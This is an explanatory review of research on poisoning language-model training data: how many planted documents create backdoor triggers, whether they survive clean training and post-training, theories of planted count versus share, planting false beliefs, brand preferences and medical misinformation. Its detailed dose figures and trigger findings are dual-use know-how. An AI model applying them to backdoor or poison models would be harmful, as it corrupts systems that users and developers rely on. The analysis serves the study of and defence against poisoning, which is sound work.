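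The number of planted examples needed to create a backdoor depends on the model and how it is trained. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter adjustment. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth of its original value, the number needed for GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with between 25 and 3,181 planted examples. Again the count mattered and the share didn't, but near the threshold, whether a backdoor formed depended on the random seed.

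Some results fit less well with the view that the number of planted documents matters more than their share. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that a trigger planted in human preference ratings failed when the planted share was below about 5%. In *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), which studied models trained on DNA sequences, no trigger had a detectable effect until planted sequences made up about 0.35% of the training data the model had seen so far. The share and the count rose together during that single training run, so the threshold could equally well be a count.

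### What further clean training removes

A backdoor can fade once the planted text stops. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after the German trigger had reached a success rate of nearly 100%. The rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents. The drop was larger in fine-tuning. When all the planted examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the success rate of the trigger for harmful requests to nearly zero.

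They also imitated post-training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it to almost zero. This test probably makes removal look easier than it is, because the new examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer would have to know what that behaviour was, though not which phrase triggers it. Even so, the result is further evidence against DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can repair a model.

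Other experiments found lasting backdoors, including Zhang and colleagues' gibberish trigger, which survived ordinary post-training. Hu and colleagues mistakenly cite Souly and colleagues for the same result, when that study's tests suggested the opposite. Hu and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence, since they put every model through a complete post-training process and some of the triggers still worked. They also found that a small number of planted documents had little effect after post-training. With 2,500 planted documents in 100 billion tokens, ten times as many as in the 250-document result, a trigger for a harmful action worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from one run, and the rate was 0.8% in a run with twenty times as much planted text, so both numbers are probably mostly noise.

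### Why the count can decide

The simplest explanation for why the number of planted documents matters rather than their share is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. If gibberish follows all 250 occurrences of a phrase, it will still follow every occurrence after another hundred billion tokens of ordinary text are added. For an ordinary claim, a larger corpus contains more pages that contradict it, so the planted documents make up a smaller share of the text on that topic.

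The response is also unusually easy to learn, because the model only has to produce random tokens after the trigger phrase and doesn't have to store any particular sequence. Memorising a biography or a passage from a book takes up much more of its capacity, which may be one reason Wei and colleagues found weaker memorisation when the same number of copies were in a larger corpus.

In theory, neural networks should be able to learn a trigger from a small share of planted examples. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a simple classifier that sorts points into two classes. An attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and a larger α makes it stand out more. If the classifier can only draw a straight boundary, the attack's success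 depends on πα². If it can also learn a new feature from the data, as real networks do, it builds a detector for the trigger and success depends on πα⁴. If π falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, α must be 10 times larger to compensate in the straight-line classifier, but only about 3.2 times larger in the one that learns features.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with Souly and colleagues' result, which is fair, but they don't derive the result from it. Their formula depends on the share of planted documents, not their number, so for a trigger of fixed strength, a small enough share still fails. In their model, a very small share can be enough when the trigger is highly distinctive, such as a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text.

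One result from DNA models does not fit well with the explanation from competing text. Two of the triggers in *Poisoning the Genome* are motifs found in natural genomes, and a third is a nullomer, a sequence that natural genomes lack. On that explanation, the nullomer should have been the easiest to learn, but it needed the most planted data in both models. The differences were small, however, and an unfamiliar sequence may be harder to recognise.

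A lack of competition also doesn't explain why models don't forget the trigger between exposures. Chang and colleagues estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model loses everything it gained from seeing a fact after training on about 100 billion more tokens. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, planted documents came about once per billion tokens, so the model saw nearly a hundred of them in any stretch of 100 billion. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart, and the model would see fewer than two in the same stretch. If models forget triggers as they forget facts, a fixed number of documents should stop being enough somewhere between those corpus sizes.

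Triggers show some sign of lasting longer than facts. Only the last hundred or so planted documents in the largest run fell within Chang and colleagues' interval, and 100 documents were too few to plant a trigger in the much shorter runs. But larger models also learn more from each exposure and may forget more slowly, which could explain the difference.

The planted text would make up 0.0000028% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, nearly sixty times lower than the lowest share that Souly and colleagues tested. The pretraining runs of Hu and colleagues don't extend the range, since their largest model has 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lacked the resources to check.

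### A theory in which the share decides

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) reach a different kind of result in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* because they study how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the planted share, ε, increases. Their theory does not include a trigger.

When they pretrained language models on partly corrupted data, they found that the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

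Δ ≈ C·ε^a

Surprisingly, the exponent a was not a whole number. A well-trained model sits near the bottom of a smooth valley in its prediction error, where the error rises with the square of the sideways distance from the bottom. A small planted share moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Halder and colleagues prove that a must then normally be 2. A fractional exponent requires some feature of the data or the training that breaks this smoothness.

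Halder and colleagues analyze a simplified model, a linear regression with P unknown numbers and D training examples. Each example carries information about only one unknown. Clean examples vary widely in size. The probability that one exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. A fraction ε of the examples are planted and carry wrong values. Before fitting, the learner reduces any value above a maximum, τ, to τ. A higher τ keeps more of the information in the rare large examples, but it also lets each planted example distort the fit more. Halder and colleagues calculate the damage at the best choice of τ in two regimes.

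When data are scarce, each unknown has only a handful of clean examples. Most unknowns receive no planted example, but where one lands, there is too little clean data to outweigh it. The damage is then approximately

K·τ^(−q) + C·ε·τ²

and choosing the best τ gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

When data are ample, many clean examples and some planted ones bear on each unknown. The planted examples get diluted, and the damage is proportional to

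(A·τ^(−(q−1)) + B·ε·τ)²

which gives ε^(2−2/q) at the best τ. With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 for scarce data and 1 for ample data. Cutting the planted share to a hundredth therefore reduces the damage to a tenth in one case and to a hundredth in the other. For q below about 1.24 the order reverses, and the exponent is smaller when data are ample.

Both regimes predict that the number of planted examples needed to do a given amount of damage grows with the dataset. If k of the D examples are planted, ε is k/D, so a fixed k does less damage as D grows. Within the same regime, an attacker would need ten times as many planted examples to do the same damage in a dataset ten times larger.

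This is compatible with the result for 250 documents because Halder and colleagues' planted examples bear on the same unknowns as the clean ones. The closest thing in their theory to a trigger is an unknown that no clean example bears on, which their formula can also describe. In the version without a penalty on large estimates, the estimate for each unknown is a ratio of two sums over the examples that bear on it. If all of those are planted, the estimate equals the planted value after a single example, however large D is. The formula therefore depends on the share of planted examples when clean examples bear on the same unknown, and on their number otherwise.

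Applying the theory to real language models is more speculative, and Halder and colleagues call the assumptions it requires "modelling hypotheses". They propose that stopping training after a finite time works like the maximum τ, because a model learns some directions quickly and others hardly at all. The exponent then becomes 2β/(β+γ), where β describes how fast the unlearned part of the clean signal shrinks during training and γ describes how fast the influence of the planted text grows. Their experiments used larger planted shares than research on triggers does, and they warn that the law may not extend to very small shares.

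### Clean text that strengthens a trigger

In some conditions, clean data help a model learn a trigger instead of diluting it. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers in prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists it wrote contained no German words. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

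Next they added up to 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other names or for no name. With all 100,000, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and never on other prompts. The same number of training steps on the planted lists alone produced no German answers, so longer training wasn't the cause. More planted lists couldn't replace the clean ones either, since the rate was at most 4.0% with 100,000 planted lists and no clean ones.

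With the total held at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were planted, and was zero when the lists were all clean or all planted. The same pattern appeared in settings with no German and no hidden signal in number lists. In one, a model learned to write like a nineteenth-century author when it saw the name Michael. It did so in at most 10.0% of its answers with 600 planted examples of outdated bird names alone, and in 71.9% with 20,000 modern bird names added.

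Clarke and colleagues attribute this to how the model learns which feature causes the response. In the planted lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could explain the hidden preference for German. The model mostly links the preference to the task, which is more prominent. Clean lists have the same task without the name or the preference, so only the name can explain the preference. When someone then mentions Michael in an ordinary conversation, the model answers in German. *SilentCall* offers related evidence. When there were at least as many clean examples as planted ones, 31 of 36 models with a backdoor gave the planted response on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

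Clarke and colleagues put the explanation into a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The expected strength of the response, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of planted examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The constant c is the penalty for attributing the planted behavior to the trigger, and a is the much smaller penalty for attributing it to the task. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones.

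With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with closely matching clean data (q = 1), the formula gives these results:

| Planted examples | Clean examples | Strength of response |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

Planting 5,000 examples among 100,000 clean ones produces a response about three times as strong as planting 500 among 10,000, even though the planted share is the same. With 500 planted examples, using ten times as much clean data barely strengthens the response. As the clean data increase without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the planted count. This matches the minimum that Clarke and colleagues found: Qwen3-8B needed about 500 planted lists, even alongside 100,000 clean ones.

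The effect depends on the trigger, because without one, clean examples directly counteract the planted ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the rate of German answers dropped to 0% in all nine settings. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Schrodi and colleagues that used no trigger, in which taking a quarter of the data from an unaltered model almost eliminated the effect.

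The clean data also have to resemble the planted data. When general instruction examples replaced the number lists, the models gave no German answers. This makes it doubtful that the strengthening is common in pretraining, where most of the corpus looks nothing like the planted pages. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, mainly on two fairly small language models and mostly with a method that trains a small set of added parameters.

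Their regression also doesn't account for two of their own findings. First, 50,000 planted lists were enough for Gemma-3-4b-it, another open model, to learn the response without any clean data. Second, and more important for web text, adding clean data weakened the response again once planted examples were so rare that a batch contained fewer than one on average. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, the trigger still worked even though planted documents would have been about 260 steps apart if each step covered 4 million tokens. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results diverged.

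### The 250 documents and disinformation

DFRLab cites the 250-document result in its audit of Russian and Chinese propaganda in Common Crawl, saying that so few documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. It doesn't mention that the models produced gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, so a reader could easily conclude that 250 propaganda articles would change what a chatbot says about Ukraine. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* explains that a trigger phrase leads to nonsense and makes no claim about disinformation. But it also says that simple attacks can "shatter even today's most advanced LLMs", although the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab used in its tests, is about 31 times larger.

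Souly and colleagues showed that a model can learn to produce gibberish after a phrase that ordinary users never type. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally. In a related test, they gave a Pythia model five batches made up entirely of planted text, and its scores on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. They found no sign that the planted documents affected anyone who didn't use the phrase, but they didn't test opinions or factual claims.

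Propaganda has to change the answers to ordinary questions, which other pages also answer. If a corpus has 1,000 other pages on a question, 250 planted pages make up 20% of the pages about it, but if it has 10,000, they make up only 2.4%. In both cases, planted pages would still make up nearly 100% of those containing a hidden trigger, so there is no reason to expect the number that works for a trigger to be enough for propaganda.

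One case in DFRLab's own audit doesn't fit its use of the 250-document figure. During 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian influence operation. That is about forty times 250, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of the site's content. Meta may have filtered the pages out, and a model can absorb a claim without being able to recite its source, so this doesn't prove that the pages had no effect. It does show that getting 250 pages into a public archive doesn't guarantee that 250 documents will reach a model's training data.

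An earlier experiment comes closer to what a propagandist would want. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used as few as 100 planted examples to make a T5 model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative, according to Souly and colleagues. Those examples were in the data for instruction tuning, a part of post-training for which developers choose the data themselves, so a campaign that only publishes web pages couldn't easily repeat it.

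The figure of 250 documents is more relevant to subjects that nobody else has written about, such as an invented name, because, like a trigger, they have no competing text. The evidence on uncontested facts also suggests a range from a few dozen to a few hundred appearances. For a claim that other pages contradict, experiments that plant the claim itself, without a trigger, are a much better guide.

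## How many planted texts it takes to change a plain claim

Without a trigger, planted text has to change the answer every user gets. To test this, researchers plant sentences that favour one side of a question and measure how far the model leans towards that side. When little other text disputes the claim, the model leans measurably after tens of thousands of planted tokens and leans no further after a few million. The model's answer is harder to shift when other text contradicts the claim, and the planted text's share of all text on the topic then matters more than the number of planted tokens.

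### The first test without a trigger

Zhang and colleagues devised the usual test, which they call belief manipulation, in the same study as their gibberish trigger. They chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 pairs of things that differ in a fact such as height or age. They picked which product to favour at random, but for the facts they always favoured the wrong side, so the planted text had Mont Blanc taller than Mount Everest and Napoleon born before Julius Caesar. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 50 questions about each pair, with an answer for each side. They put 40 of the questions into the corpus with the favoured answer and kept the other 10 for testing. The attack succeeded if the model gave the favoured answer a higher probability than the opposite one.

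Planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus. The models had between 600 million and 7 billion parameters, and after post-training their answers still consistently favored the planted side, on facts as well as products. Asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both states.

The planted text for each claim made up much less than 0.1% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues list seven sets of poisoned models, and six of them were for the trigger experiments, so each model in the remaining set must have been poisoned with all 100 comparisons. Each comparison therefore had about a million planted tokens, or 0.001% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

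Testing only one amount of planted text can't show how the effect grows as the amount increases. These models were also easier to influence than a finished product would be, because they were trained on only 5% of the usual amount of data for their design. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version, so its knowledge of mountains and rivers was probably weaker.

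### Three brand pairs at three doses

Graf and colleagues ran the same kind of test with several amounts of planted text. They reused three of the product pairs, and for each pair they wrote 60 short exchanges by hand. These favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna, for various reasons such as safety or cost. For each pair, they planted 40 of the exchanges, repeating them to reach the chosen share of the corpus, and kept the other 20 for the test.

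The experiment used models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on web text from Dolma 3, an open corpus. Each run had one brand pair planted at a share of 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%. Every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla amount, and was then post-trained on ordinary chat and safety examples with nothing planted in them.

The number of planted tokens follows from these settings:

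planted tokens = share × 40 × parameters

For the smallest model at the lowest share, that is 0.00001 × 40 × 65,000,000, or 26,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues arranged their results by model size and share, but the table below sorts them by count. The paper doesn't report these counts, which are calculated from its settings. Each shift is an average over the three brand pairs, in percentage points, relative to a clean model of the same size (one with nothing planted).

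| Planted tokens | Share | Parameters | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.001% | 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 0.001% | 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 0.001% | 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 |
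| 600,000 | 0.01% | 150 million | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.04 million | 0.01% | 260 million | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.84 million | 0.01% | 709 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 0.01% | 1.3 billion | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6 million | 0.1% | 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 0.1% | 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 0.1% | 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
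| 52 million | 0.1% | 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, the planted text's share of the training data is a poor guide to the shift on its own, and the number of planted tokens is a much better one. Between 26,000 and 2.6 million planted tokens, the shift grows by about 8 points with every tenfold increase, and every result is within 2.5 points of that trend. From 2.6 million to 52 million tokens, the shift stays between 17.6 and 20.7 points.

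In four pairs in the table, a small model and one roughly ten times larger were trained on nearly the same number of planted tokens, but the planted share of their training data differed by a factor of ten. The model with the lower share shifted 1.6 points more in one pair and 4.8, 1.0 and 1.4 points less in the other three. These differences are small next to the effect of changing the share within one model, where lowering it from 0.01% to 0.001% reduced the shift by 6.5 to 11.3 points.

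The biggest mismatch is between the shift of 11.2 points at 520,000 planted tokens and the shift of 16.0 points at 600,000. An extra 15% of planted text can't account for that difference. It may be due to chance, since Graf and colleagues report no repeat runs, or the share of planted text may also matter a little.

These results fit a rule based on count but can't prove it. The corpus always grew in step with the model, so the count equals the share multiplied by the model's size and by 40. A rule based on share, with larger models proportionally more sensitive to it, would fit the table equally well. That rule is plausible, because Chang and colleagues found that a larger model gains more from each exposure to a fact. Telling the two rules apart would require training models of one size on corpora of different lengths, as Souly and colleagues did for triggers.

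The brand preferences also had little competition. Clean models favoured the chosen brand only 52% to 55% of the time, and presumably few web pages rank Citroen against Renault. The trigger experiments had little competition either, and there too the number of planted texts mattered more than their share of the training data.

The effect may have levelled off near 20 points because the planted exchanges were copies of only 40 originals. If each was about 50 tokens long, 2.6 million tokens would hold some 52,000 exchanges, or 1,300 copies of each original. At 52 million tokens, there would be 26,000 copies of each. By then, another copy probably taught the model nothing that carried over to the 20 test exchanges. A larger set of originals might have raised the plateau.

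### What is left after post-training

At the 0.1% share, smaller models kept more of their shift after post-training. The 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%. The two largest models each kept less than 15%, which for the largest was 2.6 points.

Across the five sizes, the remaining preference is more than noise. The clean model had the lowest score at every size. If post-training had removed the preference completely, the clean model would be as likely as any of the three planted ones to score lowest at each size, and it would do so at all five about once in a thousand times.

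The case is much weaker for the two largest models, where the same calculation gives odds of one in 16. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundredfold increase in planted text made no clear difference to the remainder. In both of the largest models, the remainder was close to zero (0.1 and −0.3 points) when the planted text didn't label the speakers, for example as "User" and "Assistant". Post-training alone moved the scores of clean models by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and a remainder of 2.6 points isn't far above that. It could be a trace of the planted text, but one run per setting isn't enough to tell.

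Some of the drop may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its planted text, and each post-trained model in the chat format it had since learned. If a preference was partly tied to the original format, it would seem to disappear when only the format of the question had changed. Testing the base models in the chat format would show how much of the drop this explains.

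The planted preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did outlast post-training, in larger models and with only about a million tokens for each comparison. Their planted text imitated the chat formats of existing assistants, and they used different post-training data. Either difference could explain why the results disagree. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that post-training can remove most of a planted preference, but doesn't always.

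### Claims that other text contradicts

Churina and colleagues studied questions that, unlike brand preferences, have settled answers, such as what the capital of France is or what object hockey players hit. They used GPT-5 to produce a wrong but plausible answer to each question and checked the answers by hand. Then they continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using only true and false texts about 52 such facts. The texts ranged in style from news reports to forum posts.

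When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate was 27–33% when half of the texts were false and over 55% when at least 90% were, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which is too high for the lower end. In an earlier workshop abstract, Churina and colleagues wrote that beliefs flip with "minimal poisoned exposure", but the rates at 10% don't support that either. Some of the false answers at 10% are probably mistakes that small models would make anyway.

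The published details also let us compare count with topic share. Each training step used four texts, so a full run of about 11,600 steps included roughly 900 texts on each fact. For the 3-billion-parameter model, Churina and colleagues report the average difference between the raw scores of the true and false answers at several points in training. A difference of −4.8 means the false answer is about 120 times as probable as the true one, and +3 means the true answer is about 20 times as probable. The numbers of texts in this table are estimated from the step counts, assuming that the facts came up equally often.

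| False share | False texts per fact so far | True texts per fact so far | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 783 | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 224 | 224 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 448 | 448 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 817 | 91 | −4.5 |
| 100% | 89 | 0 | −4.8 |
| 100% | 893 | 0 | −7.3 |

The model strongly preferred the false answers after training on 89 false texts and no true ones, but it strongly preferred the true answers after 87 false texts and 783 true ones. Adding an equal number of true texts to 224 false ones made their effect much weaker than that of 89 false texts alone. At least in this kind of training, the number of planted texts therefore isn't enough to predict the outcome when other texts contradict the claim, because the balance between false and true texts matters far more.

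The comparison is flawed because the training procedure gradually reduced the size of its adjustments, so later texts had less influence. The 89 false texts in the all-false run all came early, while those in the 10% run were spread throughout. But the 224 texts in the even mixture came in the first half, when the adjustments were still fairly large, so the flaw doesn't explain their weak effect.

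Churina and colleagues describe a false share of about 90% as the saturation point. This fits the model's answers, since the rate of false answers hardly rises once most facts have flipped. But the model's preference for the false claims kept growing. The difference in scores went from −4.5 at a 90% share to −7.3 at 100%, so the false claim went from about 90 times as probable as the true one to almost 1,500 times.

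Qwen2.5's original pretraining had surprisingly little effect by the end. The runs with 10% and 90% false text finished at similar distances on either side of zero, although one would expect earlier knowledge to pull both towards the truth. This is probably because the new training was so narrow, with up to 12 million tokens on 52 facts and no other text. A web corpus would dilute the true and false texts with billions of unrelated pages, and add the true answers from many other sources.

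Such narrow training had side effects that a developer would notice. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply. Early in training, a model could produce fluent explanations for its false answers. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote that helium has an atomic number of 4 because it has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers remained, but the explanations often became repeated fragments. The effect was also weaker in Russian. Questions in English increasingly produced the planted answer, while the same questions in Russian more often produced an answer that was neither the true one nor the planted one.

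### Sudden flips and smooth curves

Single facts tended to flip suddenly. In the runs with only false text, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues put this at 100,000 tokens, but at their stated setting of 1,024 tokens per step, it is about a million, or roughly 20,000 per fact.

Even if a model's answer about each fact flips suddenly, the average over many facts can rise smoothly. Suppose that the model switches to the false answer about one fact at 50 planted texts, a second at 100, a third at 200, and so on up to a tenth at 25,600. Each doubling of the number of planted texts then adds 10 percentage points to the rate of false answers, so the average follows a straight line when the number of texts is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

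This affects how to read a dose-response curve. A rate of 30% could mean that three claims in ten have flipped completely and the other seven have barely moved. In that case, the rate is closer to the probability that a particular claim has flipped than to a measure of how far it has moved. The facts in these experiments varied widely. Even at the end of the all-false run, the score differences averaged −7.3, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the true answer was still ahead for some facts.

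Concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialised facts or facts tied to a particular time. This is surprising because well-known facts appear more often in the original training data and so should be harder to change. The false answers to the familiar questions may have been easier to learn because they were also common words, such as "ball" for the hockey puck, but the experiment didn't test this.

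### Medical misinformation in a full corpus

The experiments on true and false facts used narrow corpora, so they leave open whether a small amount of planted text can matter when a subject also has plenty of reliable text. Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), with false medical claims making up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models. This could mean a rise of 4.8 percentage points or a 4.8% increase over the earlier rate. NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, summarised the result as a "significantly greater risk of medical harm", which makes the effect sound larger than either.

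The result is hard to place on the same curve as the others because it concerns harmful answers to adversarial prompts, which needn't all repeat one planted claim. A share of the whole corpus also doesn't show how much other text covered the same topic as the false text. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, an open training corpus, and found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while names of specific medicines were among the rarest. The same amount of planted text would therefore make up a far larger share of the text about a rarely mentioned drug than of the text about blood pressure. Most of the medical text came from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, so the false text was competing mostly with research papers.

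Still, the experiment shows that a tiny share of a large corpus can affect what a model writes about a subject with a large literature. The same share was the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' experiment, where it moved base models' probabilities by 3 to 11 points.

### Implanted facts and the claims that resist

Safety researchers sometimes give a model a false belief on purpose, for example to see how it behaves when it treats a test as real. In one method, synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate thousands of articles, textbook pages and other documents that present a false claim as true, then train an already trained model further on them.

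Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of the largest in the experiments above. They normally used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In a separate test, they also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The false belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 million to 5 million tokens). At 10,000, most models gave the false answer to direct questions about the more plausible facts. Adding more documents continued to strengthen belief in the least plausible ones.

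The range overlaps with the point where Graf and colleagues' curve levelled off, but the two experiments are too different for the match to mean much. Half of the training documents in *Believe It or Not* were about one false fact, and they came after post-training, so no later training could weaken the effect. But the model was larger and had more knowledge to overcome. Slocum and colleagues also left out ambiguous answers when they calculated their rates, while Churina and colleagues kept them in the total, so the percentages from the two studies aren't comparable.

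When Slocum and colleagues kept the length of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of documents, belief in the more plausible facts hardly changed. For one implausible fact, the share of answers showing belief fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

How well a false claim takes hold depends strongly on how it fits with what the model has already learned. False claims about events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, took hold most easily. No earlier text contradicts such a claim, and the model often favoured the false version even before training on the planted text. Claims about earlier events also took hold well, as did technical errors that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Claims that contradict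 basic science or history, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, took hold least.

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict the outcome before any training. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. Across the 24 facts, that probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in most of their measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor.

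This evidence suggests that false claims about recent events are easier to implant than false claims about settled history, at least until accurate reports of the same events enter the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that well-known facts shifted more in Qwen2.5. But Churina and colleagues chose only plausible false answers, and few of those would contradict as much other knowledge as a new law of gravity would.

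Training on a claim that is hard to implant can still make a model answer direct questions falsely. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find the mistakes in a passage. More plausible beliefs held up much better. Most survived both an instruction to doubt anything learned in recent training and a debate with a second model that argued for the truth. Having Qwen3-32B reason longer before answering made almost no difference.

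Training a model to accept one false fact with this method apparently doesn't lead it to accept others. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's internal activations as it processed an answer. These words were rare when the answer relied on the implanted fact, but they did appear for false facts that the model hadn't trained on. However, the trained models got worse at telling real names from invented ones.

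In the same paper, a model learned to accept whatever fact its prompt supplied, and was then tested on false facts absent from its training. Belief in the false fact rose from 9% to 86% of answers on simple questions as the number of training facts grew to 10,000. This curve shows the effect of training on more facts, not of adding more texts in favour of one, so it isn't a dose-response curve for planted text. The result for the 25 copies is a better guide to a campaign with many separate claims, and it suggests that each claim would need its own supply of text.

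## Why low-quality text can count for more than its quality suggests

A language model might learn more from spam than from an encyclopedia if there is enough spam, even though few people would believe the spam over the encyclopedia. The argument has four premises. First, training counts every token equally, whoever wrote it. Second, copies of a claim on many sites have the same effect as independent agreement. Third, a coordinated falsehood is the same everywhere, while honest mistakes differ from one another. Fourth, junk text takes up capacity that the model could have used for facts. Experiments support the first three premises with some exceptions. The fourth holds for some kinds of junk, but apparently not for the repetitive kind that a propaganda network produces.

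### Equal weight for every token

Pretraining reduces the prediction error averaged over every token in the corpus. A token's weight in that average doesn't depend on whether the text is true or where it came from, so 500 tokens of spam count as much as 500 tokens of an encyclopedia.

Developers can correct for this by training on good sources more than once. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 planted pages and 1,000 accurate pages on a question. If developers train the model on each accurate page three times, the planted share of the training text on that question falls from 50% to 25%. But developers set the number of repeats for whole sources, not single claims, so the correction works only if the repeated sources cover the question.

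Quality filters also change the balance between sources, as *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) points out. Many filters select pages that resemble Wikipedia, but those pages can still be false. The companies behind the leading chatbots mostly don't disclose how heavily they weight each source, so outsiders can't tell how well filtering and weighting correct for low-quality text.

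### What a model can learn about its sources

A model might also learn from the corpus which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random strings in place of source names. They gave meaningless aliases to most of a set of 4,000 famous people and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about the aliases. The training data also included "definitions" that linked an alias to a person, such as xyz to Cleopatra. Definitions marked with one random string always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions marked with another never did.

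In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, marked with the same two strings but without questions or answers. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable string. Nothing in the second stage showed which string was reliable, so the model must have learned that earlier. The difference was small but consistent across 20 random seeds. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

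The cause is still uncertain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the first stage leaves the model in a state where adjusting to a reliable-looking definition also improves its answers to related questions. Their measurements of the adjustments fit this explanation but don't prove it.

This kind of learning gives limited protection against planted text, because "reliable" here means that a source agrees with the rest of the training data. In one variant, 95% of the definitions marked by the reliable string were true, and 95% of those marked by the unreliable string were false. The model absorbed the reliable string's false definitions more than the unreliable string's true ones. It is harder to explain why the model, when asked directly for the person behind an alias, did better with definitions marked by a completely new string than with those marked by the reliable one. If real websites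 worked the same way, a new site's lack of a record would not count against it. These results all come from fine-tuning on artificial data, and nobody has shown that they carry over to pretraining on web pages.

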